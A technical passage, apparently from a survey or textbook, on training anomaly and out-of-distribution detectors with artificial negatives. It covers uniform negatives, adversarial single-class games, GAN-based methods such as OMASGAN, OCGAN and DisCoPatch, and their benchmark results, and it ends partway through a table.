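Steinwart and colleagues proved that their support vector machine converges to the level set as the sample grows, but did not show how fast. In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) derive a rate for neural networks trained on n in-distribution examples and n′ negatives drawn from a known distribution μ. Each input has d dimensions, all scaled to between 0 and 1.

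The result requires three main assumptions. The density h must be smooth to a degree α, where a larger α means a smoother function. Inputs for which P(y = 1 | x) is close to one half must be rare, and an exponent q measures how rare. Training must find the network with the lowest hinge loss in a class whose depth, width and number of non-zero weights depend on the sample size. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1.

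Under these assumptions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the error in excess of the best possible falls at least as fast as

n*^(−α(q + 1) / (d + α(q + 2))), where n* is the smaller of n and n′.

The share of μ on which the accepted region differs from the level set also goes to zero, with αq in place of α(q + 1) in the exponent. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a faster decline in the error for all functions of the same smoothness. Because the smaller sample determines the rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend at least as many negatives as in-distribution examples. Adding more negatives than that does not improve the rate.

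The number of dimensions, d, appears in the denominator, so the rate is slow when d is large. With α = q = 1, halving the bound requires four times as much data in one dimension and about 2,900 times as much in 20. The theorem also requires a minimum network size that grows with the sample, a condition that can be met only with more than e^d examples. For d = 119, that is over 10⁵¹ examples. No one could collect that many, so the theorem does not apply to any real dataset with 119 dimensions, and experiments on such data can't confirm it.

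### How negatives smooth the function to be learned

Uniform negatives also help a classifier reject points unlike any of its training data. This is easiest to see when the training data include some real anomalies, so the problem is no longer strictly one-class. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, starting with the problem of using the known anomalies as the only negatives. Suppose the known anomalies are all patients with high blood pressure. A new patient with very low blood pressure resembles few healthy people but even fewer of the known patients, so the density of healthy people divided by the density of known patients is large, and the classifier accepts the reading as healthy. Mixing in uniform negatives keeps the denominator above zero, and the classifier then treats the low reading as anomalous.

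The other problem is that the average label at x, 2·P(y = 1 | x) − 1, can be discontinuous. If the normal data and the known anomalies occupy regions that touch without overlapping, the average jumps from −1 to +1 where they meet. A network with ordinary activation functions computes a continuous function, so it cannot approximate this average with an error below 1 everywhere. Adding uniform negatives to the mixture makes the average label continuous.

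In a variant of one of Lau and colleagues' examples, known anomalies lie between 0 and 0.5 and normal data between 0.5 and 1. Each density rises linearly from zero to a peak of 4 and falls linearly back to zero, and normal data and negatives have equal total weight. If half the weight of the negatives goes to uniform draws, the average label no longer jumps at 0.5 but rises gradually from −1 there to 0 at about 0.53 and 0.78 at 0.75. However, the classifier then rejects normal data below about 0.53 and above about 0.97, giving a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. If only a tenth of the weight goes to uniform draws, the average label initially rises five times as steeply.

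The same mechanism works without known anomalies. In the formula for P(y = 1 | x), the constant 1 − s keeps the denominator above zero, so the probability is as smooth as h. This requires μ to cover the data region. If the negatives stopped exactly where the data began, the probability would jump from 0 to 1. Some negatives must therefore fall among the in-distribution data, and the weights already account for them.

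Lau and colleagues prove that a network close to a smooth average label must also have a low classification error. The rate has the same form as before, except that n* is now the size of the smallest of three samples: normal examples, known anomalies and artificial negatives. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are only a few known anomalies, even if the other two samples are large. Because the guarantee relies on smoothness, the bound becomes useless without uniform negatives, but a network may still classify well. In the example with two touching regions, the function x − 0.5 separates the classes perfectly even though it does not closely approximate the jump in the average label.

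### Tests with uniform negatives

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on NSL-KDD, a dataset of computer network connections, each encoded as 119 features. They trained on 53,875 normal connections and the same number of uniform negatives. A 27-layer neural network of the kind their theory suggests failed to train, so they used a three-layer network instead.

As the training set grew, accuracy at separating normal traffic from new uniform negatives rose and then levelled off, but accuracy on two of the four kinds of real attack fell. Many attacks scored above zero, on the normal side of the boundary, while the uniform negatives scored far below it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to recognise realistic traffic, which includes real attacks. This would be expected in high dimensions, because the uniform negatives all lie far from the data and so don't train the network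 to reject anything closer. When the researchers raised the threshold until the classifier rejected 5% of held-out normal connections, accuracy on the attacks improved with more data.

The main comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are real anomalies over the possible thresholds. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of anomalies in the test set. Isolation forest, one of the methods compared, scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest of the data.

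| Attack | Random guessing | Equal numbers of negatives and examples | 30 negatives per example | Isolation forest | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.907 | 0.799 | 0.942 | 0.860 |
| Probe | 0.197 | 0.937 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.389 | 0.280 | 0.398 | 0.515 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.019 |

The classifier ranks attacks far better than chance, so uniform negatives have some value even with 119 features. They can't trace the boundary, so the ranking probably depends a good deal on how the network behaves between the negatives and the data. Removing the penalty on large weights, for example, lowered the score on probes from 0.937 to 0.882. Isolation forest uses no negatives and does slightly better on three of the four attacks.

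Zhou and colleagues take the drop at 30 negatives per example as support for their advice on how many to use. Their theorem implies that extra negatives don't improve the convergence rate, but not that they do harm, so the drop needs another explanation.

The choice of μ mattered here too, and the better choice depended on the type of attack. NSL-KDD has categorical features, such as the type of protocol, which the encoding turns into columns of zeros and ones. When Zhou and colleagues let the uniform negatives take fractional values in those columns, the score on probes fell from 0.937 to 0.811, while the score on remote-access attacks rose from 0.389 to 0.442.

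The results on other data were mixed. On Kitsune, a newer traffic dataset with 115 features, the classifier had the best score on three of seven attacks. One of these was fuzzing, which sends a system malformed inputs. The classifier scored 0.582 on it, compared with 0.348 for random guessing, and no other method did much better than chance. Zhou and colleagues also tried MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, and described each image by 1,024 features from a pretrained network. Their classifier scored above 0.9 in most categories, but a support vector machine trained as a classifier beat it in 13 of 14. NS-NN, an earlier neural method that uses 30 uniform negatives per example, scored exactly at chance in eight categories.

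In Lau and colleagues' experiments on NSL-KDD, even a few uniform negatives greatly improved the detection of denial-of-service attacks. Privilege escalation was the known anomaly, and the other three attacks, including denial of service, were new to the classifier. With no artificial negatives, the score on denial-of-service attacks was 0.345, below the 0.431 of random guessing. One uniform negative per thousand real training examples raised it to 0.744, and equal numbers of negatives and real examples raised it only to 0.793. If the rate in the theorem governed these results, having only one negative per thousand real examples should have been a severe handicap. The score on the known attack fell as the negatives increased, from 0.609 with none to 0.486 with equal numbers and 0.298 with 20 per real example.

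Across five datasets of tables, images and text, uniform negatives improved the plain classifier on 19 of 24 kinds of unknown anomaly. They improved Deep SAD, a relative of Deep SVDD that also learns from labelled anomalies, on only nine. Lau and colleagues leave open how to generate negatives more effectively, and mention adversarial negatives as an existing alternative.

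## The game between the classifier and the generator

A classifier learns little from uniform negatives once it rejects nearly all of them. A generator can supply negatives that the current classifier still accepts, and replace them once the classifier learns to reject them. But the hardest negatives are exact copies of the in-distribution data, so a generator that is free to make its negatives as hard as possible eventually ruins the detector.

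### Why hard negatives teach more

As in logistic regression, the classifier converts a raw score t into an output f between 0 and 1. A negative's loss term, −log(1 − f), has slope f with respect to t, and each training step lowers the negative's score in proportion to this slope. One negative that the classifier wrongly accepts with an output of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as 900 negatives that it confidently rejects with outputs of 0.001.

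How much each weight changes also depends on how strongly it affects t, and this effect can be larger for inputs far from the data. In logistic regression, however, the effect grows only in proportion to the input, while f shrinks exponentially as t falls. With the hinge loss, the loss has zero slope for any negative beyond the margin.

In the earlier example with 20 features, a classifier with an oversized boundary accepted about three uniform negatives in a thousand. If it confidently rejects the other 997, those three supply most of the gradient. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem with noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a density model by training it to tell real data from noise drawn from a fixed distribution. Learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables.

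The generator's gradient can also become very small. If the generator minimised log(1 − f) on its own examples, an example with a classifier output of 0.001 would give a slope of only 0.001, even though such a poor imitation has the most room for improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend the usual generator loss, −log f, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same output.

A negative is hard only relative to the current classifier, so the generator has to keep producing new ones as the classifier improves. For example, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator whose negatives progress from trivial to hard while a discriminator learns to reject them.

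A negative example with a large slope is not always useful for training. For example, a copy of a healthy pump reading labelled as a negative has a slope close to 1, but it trains the monitor to reject healthy readings.

### A game against an unrestricted adversary

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006) examines how well a detector can do when an opponent chooses the OOD inputs. Their *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) extends the analysis. One of their examples is a login system that must admit legitimate users and keep out intruders.

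The game is between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows the data distribution P exactly, so it doesn't have to learn from a limited sample. It picks a rejection function r, where r(x) is the probability of rejecting input x. Its false-alarm rate, the average of r over P, must not exceed a given δ. The adversary knows P and r, and picks the distribution Q of the OOD inputs. The learner's payoff is the average of r over Q, which is the share of the adversary's inputs that it rejects. The learner chooses r to maximize this payoff against the worst possible Q.

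If the adversary can pick any distribution, it can pick Q = P. The payoff then equals the false-alarm rate, which is at most δ. The learner can guarantee a payoff of δ by rejecting inputs that P can produce with probability δ each, and always rejecting all others. At δ = 0.05, this rule misses 95% of the intruders who imitate legitimate use.

A deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same input, does even worse. It has to accept some input that P can produce, since otherwise its false-alarm rate would be 100%. An adversary who knows the rule can send that input every time, so the payoff is zero.

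According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson, keeping r or P secret from the adversary does not improve the best guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold for every Q the adversary might pick, even by luck. The learner can guarantee more only if the adversary is barred from picking certain distributions.

### A limit on the adversary

El-Yaniv and Nisenson require Q to differ from P by a minimum amount. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

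D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x)·log₂(q(x)/p(x)),

which must be at least Λ bits. The order of Q and P matters. D(P‖Q) becomes infinite as soon as Q omits a single input that P can produce, even if the two distributions are otherwise almost identical, so a minimum on D(P‖Q) would not restrain the adversary. The 2010 paper extends the results to a family of other measures, including squared Euclidean distance.

Suppose P produces a common event 90% of the time and two rare events 5% of the time each, with δ = 0.05 and Λ = 1. A deterministic rule can reject only one of the rare events. The adversary sends the other every time, which gives a divergence of 4.3 bits and so satisfies the limit, and the payoff is zero.

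A randomised rule can reject each rare event half of the time and always accept the common one, with the same false-alarm rate of 5%. The adversary would do best by sending only the common event, but that gives a divergence of 0.15 bits, which is below the required 1 bit. To reach 1 bit, the adversary has to send a rare event at least 44% of the time, so the learner rejects at least 22% of the adversary's inputs. If the required divergence Λ is 4 bits, these minimums rise to 97% and 48%.

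When the limit has any effect, the adversary's best reply always has this form. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that it needs at most two events, and that when it uses two, one is rare and the other common. The learner can then find the best randomised rule by solving a linear program. El-Yaniv and Nisenson computed the best deterministic and randomised rules for randomly generated distributions over 50 events, with δ = 0.05. Both did badly when Λ was small. As Λ grew, the randomised rules had clearly lower worst-case miss rates, but the difference disappeared once Λ was large enough.

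The game allows only one attempt, but an intruder who can retry will soon get past a rule that rejects an input half the time. El-Yaniv and Nisenson expect several observations from the same source to help the learner, because it could accumulate evidence about that source.

Requiring a minimum divergence Λ between the distribution of the negatives, Q, and that of the data keeps the two distributions different, but it does not keep individual negatives away from real examples if every event is rare. With 100 equally likely events, an adversary that always sends the same one reaches the maximum divergence of 6.6 bits, so no achievable Λ rules this out. With continuous data such as vibration readings, the adversary can concentrate Q in a tiny interval around a typical healthy reading, and the divergence grows without bound as the interval shrinks.

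### When rejecting low density is optimal

Most one-class methods reject the inputs with the lowest density. El-Yaniv and Nisenson found no formal justification for this in the earlier literature and worked out when it gives the best guarantee. The learner must use a deterministic rule, and the adversary must have a wide enough choice of distributions. Roughly, if the adversary can favour the more common of two events, it must also be able to favour the rarer one by at least as much. It must also be able to swap the probabilities of two events that are equally common under P. The set of all distributions meets both conditions, and so does the set of distributions Q for which D(Q‖P) is at least some fixed minimum.

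Without these conditions, low-density rejection can be the wrong choice. Suppose three events have probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 under P, and δ = 0.1. The learner can reject the first or the second event but not both. Under low-density rejection, it rejects the first. If the adversary's only available distribution is (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), rejecting the first event catches 1% of the adversary's inputs, while rejecting the second would catch 2%.

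More realistically, an intruder might watch a legitimate user and repeat that user's most common action. Low-density rejection lets this intruder in every time. If the action makes up less than δ of legitimate use, a learner designed for this attack could block it completely.

For continuous data, the condition is that when two regions have equal probability under P, the adversary must be able to favour the one with the larger volume. Volume depends on the choice of coordinates, so this justification for rejecting low-density points does too.

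### From the game to two-class classification

For a finite set of events, El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the deterministic game reduces to ordinary two-class classification against an artificial class in which all events are equally likely, with the false-alarm rate kept below δ. The best classifier for this problem also gives the best guarantee in the game if the adversary has a wide enough choice. This result justifies uniform negatives by what an adversary could do, rather than by definition as in the level-set theorem.

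The 2010 paper turns the reduction into an algorithm for continuous data:

1. Divide the input space into a grid and keep only the cells that contain at least one training example.
2. Draw as many negatives as there are training examples, each from a random position in a randomly chosen cell.
3. Train a classifier to separate the examples from the negatives.
4. Set the threshold so that the classifier rejects a share of about δ of the training examples.
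5. Reject any new input outside the chosen cells, and apply the threshold to the rest.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the rule approaches low-density rejection as the number of examples grows, but they do not test the algorithm on real data. Drawing negatives only from occupied cells avoids filling a huge box with points that are easy to reject, but the detector then rejects any in-distribution input that lands in an empty cell. Smaller cells waste fewer negatives on empty space but cause more of these false alarms, and the best cell size for a finite sample is still an open question.

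The reduction also works with non-uniform negatives, as long as the ratio of their density to the data's density is higher where the data are sparse than where they are dense. A designer can therefore concentrate negatives around the edges of the data. But if the negatives follow the same distribution as the data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the condition fails.

### The general training objective

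Neural networks can play a version of this game with the logistic loss in place of rejection rates. Let p be the density of the in-distribution data, g the density of the negatives, and A the set of densities that the generator may produce. The general objective is

min_f max_(g ∈ A) { E_p[−log f(x)] + λ·E_g[−log(1 − f(x))] },

where E_p and E_g are averages over the data and the negatives, and λ is the weight on the negatives. The classifier f minimises its loss, and the generator looks for the negatives in A that raise this loss the most. If A contains only one density, there is no game and the level-set theorem applies. If A contains every density, the generator is an unrestricted adversary.

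The order of play also matters. In the objective above, the classifier moves first and the generator responds. GAN theory reverses this order, so the classifier responds to a fixed generator. *Analyzing and Improving Generative Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2020) compares the two orders when the generator is unrestricted and λ = 1.

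Suppose the classifier commits first and its highest output on any input is m. The generator's best response is to put every negative where the output is m, which adds −log(1 − m) to the loss. The in-distribution data add at least −log m. The sum is smallest at m = 1/2, where it is about 1.39. The best classifier therefore outputs 1/2 on all in-distribution inputs and can output anything up to 1/2 elsewhere.

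A classifier that outputs 1/2 for every input meets this description, so collapse to a constant is one of the optimal outcomes, just as the biased coin was optimal in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game. The theory also permits classifiers that give lower outputs to all OOD inputs, but the objective does not favour them.

In practice, training can do better than the theory requires. In two-dimensional simulations, Yin and colleagues alternated between moving negatives towards higher classifier outputs and training the classifier to reject them. When the negatives started spread over the whole space, the output was highest on the data and decreased away from it. The differences were tiny (the plotted scale ran from about 0.499 to 0.5), but AUROC depends only on the ranking. When all the negatives started in one corner, outputs stayed high in places that the search never reached.

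### How successful training destroys the signal

In the order that GANs use, the classifier responds to a fixed generator. Its best output at x is the probability P(y = 1 | x) from the level-set theorem, with h = p/g. When the data and the negatives have equal weight, this becomes

f(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + g(x)), where p is the density of the data and g is the density of the generator's examples. This discriminator is a useful anomaly detector as long as g is higher than p where anomalies occur and lower than p where normal data occur. But training the generator changes g. Wherever p(x) is greater than g(x), the discriminator's output is above 1/2, so the generator gains by producing more examples there. When no such region remains, g = p and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every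 input that the data can produce.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that g = p is the only solution for the generator. Against the best discriminator, the generator's objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between p and g that is zero only when they are identical. Changing the weight λ on the negatives does not help, because the discriminator's output at g = p is then 1/(1 + λ), which is still a constant.

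Suppose healthy readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator's readings are normally distributed with the same variance but a different mean. The table gives the best discriminator's outputs for a typical healthy reading of 0 and a suspicious reading of 3.

| Generator's mean | Output at 0 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.076 |
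| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.427 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −0.1 | 0.501 | 0.576 |

At a mean of 0.1, a perfectly trained discriminator still ranks the two readings correctly, but a small training error could reverse them. At −0.1, even a perfectly trained discriminator ranks them in the wrong order. The generator imitates the data equally well in both cases, so near the end of training the detector's ranking depends on which small errors remain in the generator.

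Where p and g are both zero, the formula gives 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. Many OOD inputs are far from the data and fall in these regions. Early in training, the generator may produce negatives there, and the discriminator learns to reject them. Once the generator has moved closer to the data, no training example keeps the discriminator's outputs low in those regions. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, a discriminator trained in the GAN order behaved unpredictably away from the data.

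The proof that g reaches p assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every step. *OpenGAN* (2021), which uses a GAN's discriminator to detect unfamiliar images, notes that such an equilibrium hardly ever exists in practice. Even so, the paper reports that it was crucial to choose among saved versions of the discriminator by testing them on real OOD examples, which a one-class learner does not have.

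### Keeping the negatives different from the data

One remedy is to stop training early, while g still differs from p. In the table, the discriminator trained against a generator with mean 1 is much more useful than the one trained against a mean of 0.1. But it is hard to know when to stop without any OOD examples. *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (2018) trains a discriminator against a network that reconstructs real examples, and lists choosing a stopping criterion among the main challenges.

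If the generator's objective rewards something other than matching the data, its best solution is no longer g = p, so its training doesn't need to be interrupted. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains the generator to produce samples at the low-density boundary of the in-distribution data. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) instead uses a generator to find examples away from the training data that the classifier labels confidently. Both methods were designed for classifiers with labelled classes, but the principle also applies to one-class classifiers. If g is concentrated where p is low, then p/(p + g) stays high among the data and low around them, even when the generator is fully optimised.

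A third remedy is to keep every negative at least a chosen distance from all training examples. This is stricter than a minimum divergence, because the generator can no longer concentrate its negatives around a typical real example. If the distance is large enough to exclude all in-distribution inputs from the permitted region, g is zero wherever p is positive. The best classifier then outputs 1 on the data and 0 on the negatives, but the objective doesn't determine its output in the gap between them. If the distance is too small, the permitted region includes some in-distribution inputs missing from the training set, and the generator can still generate them. If it is too large, the negatives contain no information about faults that resemble healthy readings.

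## Networks that generate negatives

If the generator copies the data successfully, the classifier has no difference to learn. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the generator's objective, feeding it real examples instead of noise, or finishing its training before the detector's begins. Most of these designs date from 2018 to 2021, when tests used small images and small networks, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

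### Samples that leave a classifier undecided

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* adds a third network to a GAN's generator and discriminator, a classifier that sorts images into K labelled classes. The generator minimises

β·E_G[KL(U ‖ P(y|x))] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

Here E_G is the average over generated images, P(y|x) is the classifier's probability distribution over the K classes, U is the uniform distribution over those classes, and β is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler term is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The other term is the usual adversarial one, which falls as the discriminator gives the images a higher probability of being real.

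Suppose there are ten classes and β = 1. A close copy of a training image has a low adversarial loss, but the classifier assigns a probability of 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others, which raises the total loss. For random noise, the classifier assigns similar probabilities to all ten classes, but the adversarial loss is high because the discriminator can tell the noise from real images. An image slightly unlike the training data has the lowest total loss.

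| Generated image | Discriminator's output | Classifier term | Adversarial term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of a training image | 0.5 | 1.85 | −0.69 | 1.16 |
| Slightly unlike the training images | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The classifier is trained to label real images correctly and to assign equal probability to every class for generated ones. The classifier and the generator therefore both minimise the same Kullback–Leibler term, and the generator is trained against only the discriminator. Its negatives are hard only because the adversarial term pulls them towards the real data, where the classifier is still confident, and not because the generator is trained to find images that the classifier wrongly accepts.

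The paper illustrates the value of nearby negatives with two classes of points in a plane. The classifier remained confident well outside the two classes when its 100 negatives were scattered over a square 100 units wide. When the 100 negatives came from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only around the classes, even when tested over the larger square.

When the data came from a mixture of two normal distributions, an ordinary GAN's samples covered the dense areas, while the new generator's samples lay around the edges of those areas. On MNIST, the new generator's images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, though some were still plausible digits. The method uses the classifier's confidence as a stand-in for the density of the data, which leaves it open to Li and colleagues' objection that a classifier can be confident about inputs from no known class. The paper itself notes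 that MNIST classifiers often label random noise with 91% confidence.

The main test used a 13-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and took the network's highest class probability as the score. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary training, for training with photographs of house numbers as negatives, and for training with the generator.

| OOD images | No negatives | House numbers as negatives | Generated negatives |
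|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.466 | 0.999 | 0.668 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.396 | 0.318 | 0.720 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.407 | 0.348 | 0.751 |

Training on real negatives from one foreign dataset taught the classifier to recognise that dataset but made it worse on the other two. Generated negatives helped with all three, although the classifier still accepted 61% of the scenes as in-distribution at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With house numbers as the in-distribution data, generated negatives raised the AUROC from 0.62–0.65 to at least 0.976. However, the researchers chose β, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and reported the best test result, so scores are likely to be lower when no OOD examples are available.

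The method also needs class labels. With a single class, P(y|x) and U both put all the probability on that class, so the Kullback–Leibler term is zero for every input. That leaves only the ordinary GAN objective, which rewards the generator for copying the data.

### A separate generator for the boundary

*OMASGAN* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) replaced the classifier's uncertainty with measured distances, which need no labels. Its training has three stages, followed by the training of the detector.

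The first stage trains an ordinary GAN whose generator, G, imitates the data. The second trains another generator, B, to produce samples around the edge of what G produces. In the MNIST experiments, B minimises

−m(B, G) + 0.2·d(B, G) + 0.25·s(B).

The term m is the divergence between the distributions of the two sets of samples, as estimated by a GAN discriminator. The term d is the distance from each of B's samples to the nearest of 1,024 samples from G. If m is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it stops growing once the two sets no longer overlap, and after that d keeps B's samples from moving further away.

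The last term, s, discourages B from producing the same sample repeatedly. For each pair of samples, it divides the distance between their noise inputs by the distance between the samples. Two inputs that are 2 units apart contribute 20 if their samples are 0.1 apart, but 1 if their samples are 2 apart.

In the third stage, a new generator learns to imitate the data while avoiding B's samples. Its discriminator accepts real examples and samples from G and rejects samples from B and the new generator. Finally, the detector learns to separate B's samples from both real examples and the new generator's imitations. The anomaly score adds the detector's output to an estimate of how much the input differs from those imitations.

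B stays fixed while the detector trains, so its negatives come from a fixed distribution and cannot converge to the data, as they could if the two were trained against each other. However, B's samples are hard for the first GAN and may not be hard for the detector, and once the detector rejects them all, no new ones replace them. B also follows the edge of G's samples rather than the edge of the real data, so the negatives may include any part of the data that G fails to imitate.

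On artificial data with several separate clusters, B's samples lay around the clusters' edges. Dionelis and colleagues argue from this result and from their loss that the method spreads its negatives evenly over the boundary. They prove that the loss has a minimum, but not that training will find it or that the negatives will be evenly spread at that minimum.

For the main tests, Dionelis and colleagues left out one class at a time and treated the other nine as normal. Their method's AUROC averaged 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10, exceeding the other GANs and autoencoders they tested by at least 0.24 and 0.07, respectively. They chose the settings using only normal examples, which makes these figures more realistic for a one-class detector than results obtained by tuning on OOD images. On CIFAR-10, though, results differed by 0.05 between random starting points, nearly as much as the method's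 lead.

Each part of the procedure seemed to help. On CIFAR-10, the first GAN alone averaged 0.57, the retrained generator 0.64 and the full method 0.71. The full method averaged 0.85 on the same dataset when one class was treated as normal instead of nine, which shows how much a score depends on the test protocol.

### Reconstructions as negatives

An autoencoder can also supply negatives, because its reconstructions resemble real examples without quite matching them. In *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, a network R receives a real image x with random noise η added and tries to restore the original. A discriminator D learns to accept original images and reject R's versions. R minimises

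E[log(1 − D(R(x + η)))] + 0.4·E[‖x − R(x + η)‖²].

The first term rewards restored images that D classifies as originals, and the second rewards accurate restoration. If the restorations were perfect, D could not distinguish them from the originals, so training stops when the reconstruction error falls below a small value that the researchers choose by judgement.

All the negatives in this design come from normal images, so D is never trained to reject a different kind of object. It may instead learn to recognise R's small flaws, and could then accept a sharp photograph of something unfamiliar. The method therefore passes each new image through R before D scores it. An R trained on handwritten 1s restores a noisy 1 but badly distorts a 6 or a 7, and D can reject the distorted digits more easily than the originals.

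This extra step consistently raised the scores. In tests on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, images from one, three or five categories counted as normal and the collection's "clutter" images counted as anomalies. With one normal category, putting R in front of D raised the AUROC from 0.932 to 0.942. With five, it rose from 0.913 to 0.923.

They also tested the method on footage of a walkway where only pedestrians counted as normal and cars, bicycles and skateboarders were anomalies. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, both were 16% for D alone and 13% for D with R. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 9%, but it also used motion between frames.

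*OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019) later reported less favourable results for the method. The method's AUROC on MNIST was 0.82 with D alone and 0.88 with R, compared with 0.899 for a plain autoencoder, which scores an image by its reconstruction error. The autoencoder also did better on the two other datasets in the comparison, so on that evidence the adversarial discriminator did not improve detection.

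### Searching for codes that decode to the wrong class

OCGAN addresses a weakness of reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses each image to a list of numbers, called its code, and reconstructs the image from that code. One trained on 8s has to represent many curves and strokes, so it can also reconstruct a 1 or a 6 quite accurately. Perera and colleagues found that some codes along a path between the codes of two 8s decoded to something like a 1. A real 1 would get a code in that region and therefore a low reconstruction error.

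One approach is to train an autoencoder so that every possible code decodes to the normal class. The encoder's last layer keeps each number in the code between −1 and 1. One discriminator trains the encoder to spread the codes of real images evenly over this range, and another trains the decoder to turn random codes into images that resemble real ones. If the normal class is the digit 8, a 1 should then be reconstructed as something like an 8, which gives a large reconstruction error.

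With many numbers in the code, random sampling misses some regions, and a network trained on 9s still produced an occasional 0. Perera and colleagues therefore added a search:

1. Train a separate classifier to accept reconstructions of real images and reject images decoded from random codes.
2. Draw new random codes and move each one five small steps in the direction that makes the classifier more confident that the decoded image is out of class.
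3. Train the decoder to turn the resulting codes into images that pass as real.

The search sometimes changed a digit completely, for example from a 2 into a 7. OCGAN then corrects the decoder so that the same code produces a 2. This correction stops the decoder from producing out-of-class images, whereas training a classifier to reject the 7 as a labelled negative would move the classifier's boundary. Perera and colleagues don't train the two discriminators on these images because they expect poor-quality samples to make that training worse. The separate classifier only guides the search, and the anomaly score is still the reconstruction error.

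With one MNIST digit as the normal class, the full method averaged an AUROC of 0.975. The autoencoder alone reached 0.957. Adding the discriminator for codes raised this to 0.959, the discriminator for images to 0.971, and the search to 0.975. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.657, close to Deep SVDD's 0.648, and with cars as the normal class it was only 0.531. Perera and colleagues concluded that the method works best when images show a single object without a background.

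### Two kinds of negative from one autoencoder

In *DisCoPatch*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) return to labelling an autoencoder's output as negative, but on a much larger scale. They train on random patches of 64 by 64 pixels, cut from ImageNet-1K photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, and don't use the class labels.

The generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a patch into a mean and a spread for each of 1,024 hidden variables, and its decoder builds a patch from values drawn at random from those ranges. A penalty keeps the variables close to a standard normal distribution. Each training step therefore yields two kinds of negative:

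- **Reconstructions**, which the decoder builds from the encoded values of a real patch.
- **Generated patches**, which it builds from pure random noise.

The discriminator D learns to accept real patches and to reject both kinds of negative. The standard loss for this task is

−E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(x_rec))] − E[log(1 − D(x_gen))],

where x_rec is a reconstruction and x_gen a generated patch. The paper calls its loss cross-entropy but prints a variant, with log(1 − D) for real patches and log D for negatives. The variant pushes the outputs in the same directions but has no lower bound.

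The autoencoder minimises its squared reconstruction error, plus 0.0001 times the penalty on the hidden variables, plus 0.001 times an adversarial term for each kind of negative. The adversarial terms reward patches that D accepts, so this generator does train against the detector. If both kinds of negative became perfect copies of the data, D would give every patch the same score. Caetano and colleagues rely on the negatives staying imperfect. A variational autoencoder's reconstructions usually remain blurred and its generated patches flawed.

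The two kinds of negative tend to have opposite flaws. Reconstructions lack fine detail, so D can learn to reject images with too little, such as blurred ones. Generated images often exaggerate fine detail, which can train D to reject images with too much, such as noisy ones. As the autoencoder improves, both flaws shrink and the range of detail that D accepts should narrow.

The autoencoder is needed only for training. Together the networks have about 69 million parameters, but the discriminator used after training has 6.2 million and takes up 25 megabytes. It scores a photograph in 1.6 milliseconds on a laptop-class machine, while the methods it was compared with take 9 to 31 milliseconds. Training took about 26 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

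### Reading the statistics of a batch

The discriminator's score for a patch depends on the other patches in its batch, because the discriminator uses batch normalisation. This layer subtracts each feature's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. For example, it turns a 3 into 1.22 if the feature's values in the batch are 1, 2 and 3, but into −1.22 if they are 3, 4 and 5.

After training, a network normally uses averages recorded during training instead of the current batch's statistics, so that an input's score doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch. Caetano and colleagues always use the current batch's statistics. During training, D processes real patches, reconstructions and generated patches in separate batches, so it can learn to recognise a whole batch as real or artificial.

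They measured this effect with a version of the model trained on whole photographs. In the table, "near" OOD photographs show objects from classes that are not in ImageNet-1K but are fairly similar to its classes, and "far" ones differ more. Each test batch contained only in-distribution photographs or only OOD ones.

| Statistics used for normalisation | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
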